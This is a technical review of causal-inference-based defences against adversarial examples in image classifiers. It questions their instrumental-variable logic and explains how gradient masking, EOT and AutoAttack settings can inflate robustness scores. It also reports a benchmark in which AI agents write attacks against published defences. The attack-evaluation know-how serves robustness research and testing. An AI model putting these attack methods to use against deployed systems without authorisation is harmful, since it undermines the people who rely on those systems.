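There is no confounding to remove. Random masks or noise make the prediction random, but the equality still holds because the computer draws them independently of C. Applying the loss to the network's internal features, as Tang and colleagues do in practice, doesn't change this, since those features are also functions of the pixels.

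The example with two coin tosses shows what an instrument does in this situation. The true effect of X was 2, but ordinary regression gave a slope of 3.5. Suppose a model has learned that slope and predicts 3.5X. In the four cases its predictions are 7, 0, 0 and −7, so their covariance with R is (7 + 0 + 0 + 7)/4 = 3.5. The covariance of R and X is 1, and the instrumental ratio is

3.5/1 = 3.5

The instrumental-variable estimate is 3.5, the biased slope the model has learned, because that is the effect of X on the prediction. The earlier estimate of 2 was correct only because Y was then the real outcome.

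Confounding can return if the treatment is one part of the image. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues that attributing a prediction to individual features requires interventional distributions, and that several proposals wrongly use observational ones. Blue water and turtles tend to appear together, for example, so comparing a network's predictions for photographs with and without blue water mixes the effects of both. A researcher can separate these effects without an instrument by recolouring the water, keeping the turtle unchanged and running the network again.

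### If the outcome is the correct label

Masking a photograph of a dog after it is taken does not change its label, Y. The computer also chooses the mask, R, independently of the label, so cov(R, Y) = 0. As long as the mask changes the image, the denominator of the instrumental ratio is not zero, so the estimated effect is zero for both the dog's ears and the grass behind it.

A mask changes the image after someone has recorded the label, whereas in Card's study, growing up near a college changed how long a young man stayed in school before his wages were determined.

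For an image with thousands of pixel values, a zero ratio means only that the changes the mask makes have no effect on the label. Other changes could still affect it. Akbar and colleagues have the closest published analysis of this problem. In their simulation, the treatment has 32 dimensions, and random changes move it in the 31 directions that do not affect the outcome. The instrumental equation can rule out any weight on those 31 directions but leaves the size of the effect in the remaining direction undetermined. Plain instrumental regression was unstable in this simulation and generally did badly.

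They prove that, in the linear case, their remedy of adding an ordinary prediction loss with weight α is equivalent to the min-max problem of minimising the model's error under the worst random change within a set that grows as α shrinks. Treating a mask consistently as an "IV-like" variable would thus lead back to something resembling adversarial training, with masks in place of pixel perturbations.

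CAFE's instrument varies with the correct label only because the attacker used the label to compute the perturbation. The outcome therefore influences the instrument, which is the reverse of what instrumental-variable estimation requires.

Masking might help estimate a causal effect if Y is the label that human annotators choose when they see the pixels, as Liu and colleagues define it. If annotators labelled the masked pictures, the masks could change their answers, for instance by hiding a tortoise's feet. The mask would then be a legitimate source of random variation in what people see. CiiV instead reuses the original labels for every masked version. A researcher who did collect new labels would control the pictures completely, and so could estimate the effect by comparing the answers directly, without an instrumental variable.

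### How the causal account can be defended

One argument for these methods is that the confounding enters earlier, during training. In the coin example, a model trained on the confounded data predicts 3.5X. Nothing confounds the trained model's prediction, but it is the wrong function of X. Tang and colleagues seem to mean something similar. In an appendix, they attribute adversarial vulnerability to the network's failure to separate an object from its context. Grass often appears with dogs, so the network learns a "dog" feature that includes grass, and an attacker who alters the grass's texture can make the whole feature collapse.

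This is a good answer to the objection that predictions are not confounded, but it does not make the mask a valid instrument. Correcting the weights requires information about how the real outcome responds. The coin R revealed the slope of 2 because Y changed with R, whereas the labels do not change with the mask.

Random changes during training can still help. In Akbar and colleagues' linear model, changes that do not affect the outcome never increase confounding bias. The researchers also tested the idea on real measurements for which they could work out the true effect. A laptop screen showed 3 × 3-pixel images, a webcam recorded them, and a light sensor measured the brightness. A hidden variable controlled two small lamps, one affecting the webcam and the other the sensor. Adding Gaussian noise to the recorded images brought the estimate closer to the true effect, and adding the instrumental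 loss improved it further. The number of training examples stayed the same, so the gain did not come from more data.

That result makes it more plausible that masks or noise could reduce a network's reliance on spurious patterns. The designer still has to choose changes that act on those patterns, which Akbar and colleagues admit may require knowledge of the particular problem. Without it, they suggest using every available change that doesn't affect the outcome, in the hope that some of them alter a spurious feature.

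A second argument for these methods is that the causal model only has to inspire good regularisers. Tang and colleagues call CiiV a "causal regularization". If so, it doesn't matter much whether the mask satisfies the textbook conditions, and CiiV's gain over masking alone is real however it is explained. This argument succeeds in engineering terms, but the theory deserves credit only if it leads to better regularisers than trial and error would.

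There is little evidence that these methods estimate a causal effect. CiiV's earlier and later losses penalise opposite terms of its linear model, yet the sampling layer provided about the same share of the gain with both. Tang and colleagues describe masking without the causal loss as an approximation of CiiV, because the ordinary classification loss already pushes the network to make the same prediction under different masks. Hua and colleagues report that replacing the L1 norm in CausalIB's causal loss with the L2 norm lowered accuracy under PGD on MNIST from 53.71% to 45.62%, which removed more than half of the 15 points that the causal term had added. Both norms are zero for exactly the same networks, and the causal derivation gives no reason to prefer one. For CiiV, the same substitution lowered accuracy by less than a point.

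The third defence limits the claim to fragile patterns. Tang and colleagues give the example of a keyboard, which often appears beside a monitor and so confounds the recognition of monitors. They argue that CiiV can ignore this confounder because an attacker cannot add or erase a keyboard within the perturbation budget. But the attacker only needs to change the pixels so that the network's internal keyboard feature responds, or stops responding, while the image looks the same to a person. Their own example of the grass and the dog works this way.

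Restricting the confounders also comes close to circular reasoning. If "fragile" means "destroyed by the mask", the mask cannot pass on a fragile pattern, and the exclusion restriction holds by definition. Tang and colleagues criticised Ilyas and colleagues' definition as circular. To avoid the same problem, they would need evidence that the patterns their masks destroy are spurious as well as fragile. Restricting the confounders also does not settle what Y is, whichever patterns count as confounders.

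### A placebo for the instrument

To separate a causal gain from ordinary regularisation, an experiment could replace the instrument with a placebo that violates the instrumental-variable conditions, keeping the network, loss and amount of noise the same. If the placebo worked just as well, the original instrument's validity could not explain the improvement.

Tang and colleagues' Confounded-Toy images would suit such a test, because the shape determines the class and the coloured blocks are a known confounder. One network would train with masks that hide varying amounts of the image but always leave the blocks visible. This matches CiiV's linear model, in which the confounding term is the same under every mask, so the causal loss should penalise any reliance on colour. A second network would train with masks that hide the blocks in proportion to the rest of the image. These masks violate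 that assumption, so the loss should no longer penalise reliance on colour.

If CiiV works through its causal loss, the masks that leave the blocks visible should do more to stop the network from using colour. If it works mainly as random data augmentation, the masks that hide the blocks should do more, because they make colour a less reliable clue. The tester would measure accuracy on images whose colours point to the wrong class and accuracy under attack.

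Varying the confounding would also be useful. If each colour appeared a third of the time in every class, there would be no confounding to remove, and any robustness the causal loss still added would have to come from something other than deconfounding. Akbar and colleagues varied the strength of confounding in their simulation and found that the error of ordinary regression grew with it.

The confounders in natural photographs are unknown, but a placebo test is still possible. A placebo loss could multiply each output by its own mask's coverage instead of the other mask's. In the earlier example without confounding, masks that showed 0.5 and 0.3 of the image gave outputs of 5 and 3, and the correct loss was zero. The placebo loss is |0.5 × 5 − 0.3 × 3| = 1.6. Because the placebo loss penalizes the network for using the content, training with it should give clearly worse results than training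 with the correct loss if the linear model describes real networks. The tester would have to tune the weight β separately for each loss and use masks that differ substantially in coverage.

The published ablations of CiiV and CausalIB mostly do not test whether the methods estimate a causal effect. They remove the causal loss and keep the masks or noise, which shows that the loss helps but not why. Varying the loss's weight does not show why either. On CIFAR-100, raising CiiV's initial β from 0.01 to 1 increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 20.85% to 25.02% and lowered clean accuracy from 59.85% to 55.26%. Both an ordinary regulariser and the removal of a confounder that helps to classify ordinary test images would have this effect.

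Tang and colleagues accidentally ran something close to a placebo test when they tried the simpler mask formula. If the code follows the printed formula, that mask is nearly constant and so violates the relevance condition. In the later version of the paper, accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.05% with this formula and 43.23% with the default one. But drawing the exposure once per pixel instead of three times raised accuracy to 57.25%. The coverage α in the causal loss does not measure the exposure, although a defender of CiiV could argue that the exposure is itself a random instrument.

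Zhang, Zhang and Li provided the best evidence that a correct causal structure matters when they tested Deep CAMA, which uses no instrument, with deliberately wrong causal graphs. They could do this because they had generated the data and knew the true graph, which nobody knows for CIFAR-10.

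## How defences with random inputs fare against adaptive attacks

Most of CiiV's robustness seems to come from the random exposure of its pixels, so its scores mean little unless the attacks could handle that randomness. CausalIB and CausalDiff also draw random numbers each time they classify an image. The trained CAFE, ADML and HICAT networks don't, which makes them easier to test.

### Why a single draw misleads an attack

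Suppose a defence shows its network one of two versions of an image, version A 40% of the time and version B 60% of the time. Brightening one particular pixel slightly raises the loss by 4 in version A and lowers it by 1 in version B. On average, it changes the loss by

0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1

so an attacker should brighten the pixel. But an attack that computes its gradient from a single draw gets version B 60% of the time and darkens the pixel instead.

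In this simple case of gradient masking, running PGD for more steps doesn't help. PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, so the large effect in version A moves the pixel no further than the small one in version B. With a fresh draw at every step, the pixel gradually darkens until it reaches the wrong end of the perturbation budget. The attack has then converged, but has made the network more likely to classify the image correctly.

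Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradients from many draws before taking the sign. With 20 draws, the average is positive if version A comes up at least five times, which happens 95% of the time. Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, give the general rule for K independent draws:

average of ‖ĝ − μ‖² = V/K

Here μ is the true average gradient, ĝ is the attacker's estimate of it and V is the variance of a single draw. In the example, μ is 1 and V is 6, so the typical error is about 2.4 with one draw and 0.5 with 20 draws. The attacker needs four times as many draws to halve the error.

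An attack can often succeed without EOT. If a pixel's gradient averages 1 and has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3, a single draw has the right sign 63% of the time. Over 20 PGD steps of 2/255, the pixel moves a net distance of about 10/255 in the right direction, enough to reach the limit of 8/255. Standard attacks without EOT also break most of the random preprocessing defences that EOT originally broke, because those defences have too little randomness.

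Randomness gives the defender a real advantage because the attacker has to choose a perturbation before the defence makes its draw. In the example, an attacker who knew the draw could brighten the pixel for version A and darken it for version B, raising the loss by 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 on average. An attacker who has to choose beforehand can raise it by only 1 on average. Ye and colleagues derive the same comparison for whole images. The apparent robustness is illusory only when an attack fails to find even the perturbation that raises the average loss by 1.

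This advantage depends on different random draws being vulnerable to different perturbations. CiiV's causal loss reduces that difference, because when the masks have nearly equal coverage, it trains the network to respond similarly to all of them. A perturbation that fools the network under one mask will then probably fool it under others. If the loss improves robustness, it must do so by making the learned features more stable.

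### The two versions of AutoAttack

The standard version of AutoAttack is meant for deterministic networks. Its gradient attacks use a single pass through the network at each step, which is enough when every pass gives the same output. A separate version for randomised defences runs Auto-PGD with two different loss functions and averages each gradient over 20 passes. It omits the standard version's search for the smallest perturbation and its attack that uses only queries. Since September 2021, the *auto-attack* software has included automatic checks for cases where the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient.

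AutoAttack has another weakness with random networks. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAttackFix* that AutoAttack evaluates an adversarial example only once to decide whether it works. If the network misclassifies the example on that random draw, AutoAttack counts the image as broken and doesn't look for a better perturbation, although the network might classify the same example correctly on the next draw.

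Counting every chance mistake as a successful attack makes the defence look worse than it is. But if the tester saves the adversarial images and classifies them again, many of these successes disappear and the defence looks better than it should. It is fairer to fix the adversarial image first and then measure how often the defence classifies it correctly with fresh random draws. Ye and colleagues did this with 16 draws per image for their PGD tests, but their AutoAttack scores use the software's own count.

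Tang and colleagues do not say which version of AutoAttack they ran on CiiV. The standard version is the default, and RobustBench, which uses it, accepts only models with a deterministic forward pass. The AutoAttack results appear only in the later version of the CiiV paper, which omits the separate EOT test found in the earlier version.

### Fewer exposures, higher scores

CiiV draws a random exposure for each pixel value several times and averages the results. The later version of the paper varies the number of draws, N, on CIFAR-10. The table's last column comes from the linear model with equal weights. It is the combined effect of an attack at 8/255 on a mid-grey image, divided by the standard deviation of the exposure noise. This calculation uses the earlier version's noise range of 0.9 and counts only the channel that responds to light.

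| Draws N | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Attack relative to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.44% | 57.25% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 85.84% | 48.36% | 3.3 |
| 3 (default) | 86.89% | 43.23% | 4.0 |
| 4 | 87.71% | 40.14% | 4.6 |
| 5 | 88.29% | 37.87% | 5.2 |

Reducing the number of draws from five to one raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 19 points and lowers clean accuracy by six. With one draw, CiiV scores higher than the default CiiV combined with adversarial training, which reached 54.21%.

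The noise may really be protecting the network. With one draw, the perturbation is less than half as large relative to the noise as with five, so a network trained on single-draw inputs has to rely on patterns that survive heavy noise. An attacker has to change those patterns, which is hard when each input value can change by at most 8/255.

Alternatively, AutoAttack may fail more often when the input is noisier. Averaging several exposures inside the network also averages their gradients, much as EOT does, so CiiV with five draws gives the attacker a steadier gradient than CiiV with one. If AutoAttack ran without averaging gradients itself, CiiV's score under AutoAttack would rise as the number of draws, N, fell, even if the network were no more robust.

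Both effects probably contribute, and the ablation can't separate them because changing N changes both the defence and the attack. A tester could keep each network fixed and raise the number of EOT draws from 1 to 20, 100 and beyond. If the network with N = 1 kept its 14-point lead over the default, the noise would explain the lead. A tester could also make adversarial examples against the network with five draws, where the gradients are cleaner, and try them on the network with one.

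The gain is large enough that the second explanation is hard to dismiss. Where attacks matter, 14 points of robust accuracy are usually worth more than four points of clean accuracy, so a defender who trusted the 57.25% would have little reason to keep N = 3 as the default. In the earlier version, Tang and colleagues noted that a single draw increased robustness in the l∞ norm but gave unstable results in other settings.

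### The checks on CiiV

Tang and colleagues followed a published checklist for detecting faulty evaluations, and CiiV passed. They deserve credit for running so many checks, but CiiV was almost certain to pass several of them.

Accuracy under 20-step PGD fell to zero when the perturbation budget grew from 8/255 to 64/255, which would not happen if the defence's gradients were useless. But even an inefficient attack should succeed at 64/255, so the check is little evidence of the attack's efficiency at 8/255. Accuracy also levelled off when PGD ran for more steps, but it would do the same in the example with two versions of an image, where the pixel gets stuck on the wrong side.

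Attacks that do not use gradients would be a better check, because gradient masking cannot mislead them. Tang and colleagues tried three. The simplest added Gaussian noise to each image once, within the budget, and lowered CiiV's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 75.00% to 74.89%. Their random search did this 100 times and kept the most damaging result. SPSA, the third, estimates the gradient by nudging the whole image in random directions and comparing the network's outputs. They ran it for 20 steps with 16 samples per step. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10 from the earlier version of the paper:

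| Network | No attack | 20-step PGD | Random search | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 87.44% | 0.22% | 75.77% | 70.46% |
| PGD adversarial training | 71.65% | 37.03% | 68.82% | 70.52% |
| Randomised smoothing | 80.81% | 21.74% | 78.08% | 77.95% |
| CiiV | 75.00% | 38.03% | 74.24% | 74.94% |

The first row shows that these attacks were weak even against an undefended network. PGD fooled that network on nearly every image, but SPSA left it with 70.46% accuracy, so SPSA's failure against a defended network does not show that the defence is robust. In the later version, Tang and colleagues doubled the budget for the gradient-free attacks and still found them much weaker than the gradient attacks. They took this as reassurance, since gradient-free attacks should not beat gradient attacks on a sound defence, but attacks this weak would do worse even if the defence were unsound.

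The EOT test in the earlier version is more informative. Averaging over ten draws at each PGD step lowered CiiV's accuracy by 2.5 points, from 38.03% to 35.57%. This suggests that the single-draw gradient for the default CiiV was not grossly misleading, at least under PGD. Randomised smoothing was less robust to begin with, but averaging lowered its accuracy by a similar amount, 2.1 points, from 21.74% to 19.62%. Tang and colleagues nonetheless call CiiV "effectively immune to obfuscated gradients" and find randomised smoothing much more vulnerable.

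Another attack, meant to be stronger, added the consistency loss to the objective that PGD maximises. This lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 36.56%. On MNIST, however, accuracy rose from 95.80% to 98.29%, so the extra term weakened the attack there.

The results in the l2 norm look like failures of the attacks themselves. PGD with an l2 budget of about 0.5 lowered the accuracy of randomised smoothing from 80.81% to 56.16%, but that of CiiV only from 75.00% to 74.54%. The Carlini–Wagner attack did not lower CiiV's accuracy, with or without a particular wrong class as its target.

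### A problem with the substitute gradient

CiiV's exposure layer may cause these failures. When a pixel's value plus its noise, u, is positive, the layer's substitute gradient is 1/u. This is 1.4 at u = 0.7 and 1,000 at u = 0.001, although the pixel matters no more in the second case. An l2 attack scales the whole gradient to a fixed length, so a few pixels whose noise happened to bring u close to zero account for most of each step. These pixels change from step to step because the noise changes. An l∞ attack is less affected because it uses only the signs of the gradient's components.

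Averaging over draws improves such a gradient slowly, because the draw with the smallest u dominates the average. If the positive values of u are evenly spaced from zero, 10 draws reduce the random error about as much as 5.5 equally weighted ones would, and 100 draws about as much as 16. The ten draws in the EOT test therefore reduced the error less than ten equally weighted draws would have, and better gradients could probably produce a drop larger than 2.5 points.

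An attacker who knows the design can avoid the problem. For all but the brightest pixels, the probability that a pixel value v becomes 1 is

(v + ω)/(2ω)

where ω is the range of the noise. This probability rises at a constant rate of 1/(2ω), or 0.56 with ω = 0.9. An attack could run the real layer forwards, use this constant as its gradient backwards and average over many draws. No pixel would then dominate because of an accident of the noise.

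Tang and colleagues tried a related attack, BPDA, which treated the sampling layer as if it left the image unchanged. CiiV kept 63.82% accuracy, far more than under ordinary PGD. They concluded that the sampling does not obfuscate gradients, but an attack weaker than PGD can't establish that. They describe the resulting adversarial examples as deterministic, so their attack seems to have skipped the random layer in the forward pass too. If so, it computed gradients for smooth images, though the network was trained on noisy ones.

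### What happened to similar defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke several randomised defences in 2018. One was stochastic activation pruning, which randomly drops some of a network's internal activations and so resembles CausalIB. By averaging the gradient over several random draws, they reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. A defence that randomly resized and padded ImageNet photographs also fell to 0% accuracy at that budget.

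In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences, including ME-Net, which is closer to CiiV. ME-Net hides a random selection of pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Like CiiV's masks, this is supposed to destroy the fine structure of a perturbation while preserving the image's overall content.

EOT alone is sometimes too weak. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, studied defences that apply a random series of changes to each image. The best known, BaRT, had done well under BPDA, but they found that BPDA is ineffective against it. They then built the strongest such defence they could, using a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A common EOT attack reduced its accuracy by 19%, while an attack they designed for noisy gradients reduced it by 83%. These figures make CiiV's good result under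 BPDA and small loss under EOT less reassuring.

A 2024 defence called *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* combined random changes to the image with several resolutions and layers of the network. Attacks on it produced perturbations that looked like the target class, which many people took as a sign of robustness. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues found that its randomness and its way of combining predictions caused severe gradient masking. They reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 4% using standard adaptive techniques. Tang and colleagues similarly cite the recognisable structure in CiiV's perturbations as evidence for their defence, but this structure is not reliable evidence of robustness either.

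The evidence for retina-like sampling as a defence remains thin. In *Enhancing Vision Robustness to Adversarial Attacks through Foveal-Peripheral and Saccadic Mechanisms*, Liu, Tso and colleagues (2025) sample an image densely at the centre of gaze and sparsely elsewhere, then predict the missing parts. They report strong robustness with random eye movements and greater robustness with trained ones, but their conference abstract gives no numbers and doesn't name the attacks. An attacker should also find trained eye movements easier to predict than random ones.

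Ye and colleagues' defence, *DIGN*, is a recent case where the two explanations are again hard to separate. It freezes an adversarially trained network and inserts small trainable units before its activations. It also adds Gaussian noise to every image and, at test time, smooths the result with a filter. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.99% to 76.11%. That is higher than the best score in Bunzel's survey of RobustBench, although DIGN uses a fairly small network and adds only about 6% more parameters.

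In the ablations, DIGN without the filter scored 69.99%, and its accuracy fell as the attack averaged over more draws. When Ye and colleagues also switched off the noise at test time, AutoAttack accuracy fell to 37.38%, almost ten points below the original network. The trainable units therefore didn't make the underlying network more robust, at least on images without the noise it had adapted to.

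They also found that gradients from different noise draws were nearly at right angles. They argue that a single perturbation therefore can't exploit much of the network's sensitivity, but their formula also implies that an attacker needs many more draws to find the direction the gradients share. They tested the complete system against attacks that use exact gradients and attacks that use none, which is more than most such papers do, but nobody else seems to have tested it yet.

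### Whether anyone has attacked the causal defences

No causal defence in this group seems to have faced an independent adaptive attack. Hua and colleagues re-tested CiiV with AutoAttack, and the CausalDiff paper did the same for Deep CAMA, but AutoAttack is not adaptive. Researchers have attacked likelihood maximisation, the first stage of CausalDiff, but not the complete method.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) observe in *AutoAdvExBench* that the research community usually doesn't count breaking a single defence as a contribution, so published attacks tend to cover eight or more defences at once. A defence with few citations can therefore go untested for years, and the lack of a published attack is not evidence that it works. Carlini, Rando and colleagues also count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective.

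*AutoAdvExBench* measures whether AI agents can do this work. The benchmark gives an agent the code of a published defence and 1,000 images, and the agent must write a program that produces adversarial examples within the usual budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy under attack falls below half its clean accuracy. To build the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 distinct defences with public code. They could get the code from only 46 papers to run. This gave them 51 real implementations, and they added 24 simplified ones from a teaching course.

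Their agent first gets the defence to run, then makes it differentiable, then tries FGSM and finally PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in the March 2025 version, it completed these four stages on 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 real implementations respectively, so it broke 21% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching versions but only 13% of the real ones.

At the first stage, the agent sometimes had a correct version of a random defence running but rejected it because its outputs did not exactly match the reference, which they never would with fresh random numbers. When gradients were obfuscated, the agent never correctly identified a fix. However, it broke all three implementations of Mixup Inference, a defence that blends each input with randomly chosen images, and reduced the accuracy of one from 93.4% to 1.9%. Its best attack on *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*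 left 83.7% accuracy, compared with 85.2% without an attack. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues had already shown that this defence does badly against attacks designed by people, so an agent's failure to break a defence is poor evidence that the defence is robust.

Scores improved quickly. In the conference version later in 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences. Their strongest ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the teaching versions. Coding agents have become far more capable since then, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do.

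The 46 papers include stochastic activation pruning and BaRT but none of the causal defences. Adding CiiV and CausalDiff would provide a cheap first independent test, because both have public code and an attempt by the agents in the March 2025 version cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. A successful attack would show that the implementation it broke is not robust, although Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have run some defences with poor settings.

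### Randomness with a guarantee

Randomised smoothing also relies on noise, but it comes with a proof. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and returns the class that the network chooses most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the network chooses this class with probability p, where p is above one half, no perturbation shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

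can change the majority answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations of a normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed radius is 0.32 in the l2 norm. It covers every attack within that radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, and doesn't depend on gradients.

The guarantee is much less useful for the usual l∞ budget. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of l2 length 1.74. With σ = 0.25, the guarantee covers this perturbation only if the network chooses a different class for fewer than two in a trillion noisy copies. A larger σ makes this requirement easier to meet but hides more of the image.

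The tester also has to estimate p by sampling. If ten noisy copies all receive the same answer, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 0.501, which gives a radius of less than 0.001. Tang and colleagues used ten copies when they compared CiiV with randomised smoothing. Ten copies are enough to measure accuracy under an attack, but the comparison leaves out the guarantee that distinguishes smoothing from other random defences.

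They do not offer a guarantee for CiiV, but the exposure step provides a simple one. If the original and attacked images are exposed with the same random numbers, the network receives exactly the same input unless the perturbation flips at least one exposed value between 0 and 1. With three draws in each of the two channels, changing one pixel value by 8/255 flips at least one exposed value with a probability of at most 6 × 0.0174, or about 10.5%. Even if the network were certain of the right class beforehand, this argument could guarantee its majority answer against changes to only four of the 3,072 pixel values. A full l∞ attack flips about 320 exposed values on average in a mid-grey image. A more careful proof might cover somewhat larger changes, but for attacks at the usual budget, the evidence for CiiV's robustness depends entirely on how well people have tried to break it.

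## Computing cost and comparison with the strongest adversarial training

Even a causal defence that withstood every attack would need to compare well with adversarial training given the same amount of computing. Adversarial training is slow because it attacks every training image before learning from it. CiiV and CausalIB skip this step, while CAFE, ADML and HICAT keep it and add more computation.

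### The work per training image

Training compute can be measured in forward and backward passes through the network, counting one of each as a single pass. Ordinary training needs one pass per image. PGD adversarial training with ten steps needs about eleven, ten for the attack and one to update the weights. Skipping the weight gradients during the attack saves roughly a third of the computation in each attack step, which lowers the total to about 7.7.

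The papers on CiiV, CAFE and ADML give no training times in their main text, so the figures below are estimates from the procedures they describe.

| Method | Passes per image in each epoch | Epochs | Total per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 11 | 120 | 1,320 |
| CiiV, nine masks | 9 | 110 | 990 |
| CausalIB | about 1 | 50 | 50 |
| CAFE | 11, then about 22 | 120, then 120 | 3,960 |
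| ADML | 11, then at most 11.5 | 120, then 10 | 1,435 |
| HICAT | about 23 | 100 | 2,300 |
| CausalDiff | about 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The totals can be compared only between networks of the same size. Each CausalDiff pass goes through a diffusion model and a very large encoder, so it takes far more compute than a pass through a ResNet-18.

CiiV's loss compares every pair of masks, and each mask requires its own pass. If every update uses all nine masks, CiiV saves less than a fifth of the computation of adversarial training, and none if the attack skips the weight gradients. On CIFAR-100, Tang and colleagues measured 23.05% accuracy under AutoAttack with nine masks, 22.61% with five and 21.03% with two. Using two masks instead of nine reduces the computation to less than a quarter and lowers accuracy by only about two percentage points.

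CausalIB is cheaper still. It adds its noise after the convolutional layers, so extra draws repeat only the small final layer.

CAFE adds the most computation to adversarial training. It starts with a robust network, trains h and g on that network's features, and then trains a second network from scratch, using an attack and a causal inversion for each image. If both take ten steps, each image needs about 22 passes in the second training run, and the whole procedure takes three times as much computation as plain adversarial training, not counting the training of h and g. A trainer could reduce this by computing the helpful perturbations once and storing them.

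ADML adds less than 9% to the computation used to train the network it starts from, because it runs for only ten epochs. Computing its extra loss takes at most two passes for half of each batch. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the extra epochs alone don't explain ADML's gain, since a variant trained on all attacked images for the same ten epochs did no better than standard training. But on Tiny ImageNet, that variant gained 3.9 points, compared with 5.8 for ADML.

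HICAT searches twice per image, for a harmful perturbation and a helpful one, and makes a further pass for the background. The estimate of 23 assumes that the second search also takes ten steps. Sharing one helpful perturbation per class, as Dong and colleagues do, would lower the estimate. Luo and colleagues trained each CIFAR network on a single RTX 4090 graphics card and used two H100s for ImageNet, where they cut the attack to two steps.

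Kim et al. and Lee et al. similarly reduced computation on Tiny ImageNet. PGD was too slow, so they trained with FGSM, which needs about two passes per image.

Deep CAMA needs only one or two passes per training image, but at test time it has to evaluate every possible label, which takes ten evaluations per image for CIFAR-10 and a thousand for ImageNet.

### What CiiV's extra passes buy

Tang and colleagues used the same architecture to train defences that need little computation and defences that need a lot, so robustness can be compared with computation. The accuracies are measured under l∞ AutoAttack, and the pass counts are again estimates.

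| Defence | Passes per image | CIFAR-10 | mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 1 | 40.10% | 6.93% |
| FGSM adversarial training | 2 | 37.94% | 3.70% |
| CiiV | 9 | 43.23% | 8.73% |
| CiiV with RandAugment | 9 | 47.14% | 18.87% |
| CiiV with FGSM adversarial training | 10–18 | 50.93% | 18.76% |
| PGD adversarial training | 11 | 43.18% | 13.52% |

Randomised smoothing achieves most of CiiV's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with about a ninth of the training compute. However, it is slower than an ordinary network at test time because it processes ten noisy copies of each image.

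CiiV with RandAugment, a standard set of random changes such as rotations and colour shifts, offers the best trade-off between robustness and computation in the table. RandAugment adds almost no computation and more than doubled CiiV's robust accuracy on mini-ImageNet, though it gave an ordinary network no useful protection. The comparison favours CiiV because Tang and colleagues didn't try RandAugment with adversarial training. The scores of all the defences with random inputs may also be too high if AutoAttack did not average its gradients.

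CiiV doesn't reliably benefit from a larger network. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 43.23% with ResNet-18 to 38.24% with WideResNet-34-10, which needs roughly twelve times as much computation per pass. On CIFAR-100, it rose by about two points. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, adversarial training improved with network size, from 49.5% with ResNet-18 to 52.8% with WideResNet-70-10 on CIFAR-10. A defender with a large computing budget would therefore benefit more predictably from spending it on adversarial training.

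### CausalDiff pays at test time

Adversarial training produces a network that classifies images at the normal speed. CausalDiff has to run an optimisation for every image, and Zhang and colleagues measured how long this takes. These are their times for one CIFAR-10 image on an A6000 graphics card:

| Classifier | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 0.011 |
| CausalDiff, purification only | 0.29 |
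| DiffPure | 2.22 |
| CausalDiff without purification | 4.62 |
| CausalDiff | 4.97 |

On an A6000, CausalDiff takes about 450 times as long to classify an image as an ordinary WideResNet, and on a newer RTX 4090 it takes about 700 times as long. Classifying a million images on one A6000 would take 57 days with CausalDiff and three hours with the WideResNet.

Inferring the causal factors takes most of the time. Each of the ten inference steps tests the factors at ten noise levels, so this stage alone needs about 100 evaluations of the diffusion model. That fits the measured times much better than the 16 evaluations suggested by Zhang and colleagues' count of five purification steps, ten inference steps and one classification. The causal stage raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about eight points, at 17 times the computing time of purification alone.

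CausalDiff's slowness also makes it hard to test and discourages the attacks that would show whether it works. A 100-step attack that averages 20 random draws per step needs 2,000 runs of the defence for each image. For the 512 images in the original evaluation, the forward computation alone would take about 59 days on one A6000 at the measured speed. Processing images in batches should shorten this, but computing the gradients would add time.

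Training also takes a lot of compute. On CIFAR-10, CausalDiff trains for 1,440 epochs to generate images and another 560 to separate the factors and classify. It can't reuse an existing classifier, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation.

### The same baseline at three different strengths

Three of the papers train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with standard PGD adversarial training and test it with AutoAttack at 8/255. The results should be nearly identical, but Tang and colleagues report 43.18% accuracy, Kim and colleagues 43.0%, and Lee and colleagues 49.5%. The 6.5-point difference between the last two is about twice the 3.2 points that CAFE adds to standard training.

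The higher figure is not a fluke. Gao and colleagues, who re-tested GAIRAT, measured 48.57% for their own standard ResNet-18. The ADML paper's baselines are also stronger for every training method it shares with the CAFE paper:

| Training method (ResNet-18) | CAFE paper, without CAFE | CAFE paper, with CAFE | ADML paper, without ADML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.0% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| TRADES | 46.1% | 46.7% | 50.7% |
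| MART | 45.5% | 46.2% | 50.8% |
| AWP | 46.9% | 47.8% | 54.0% |

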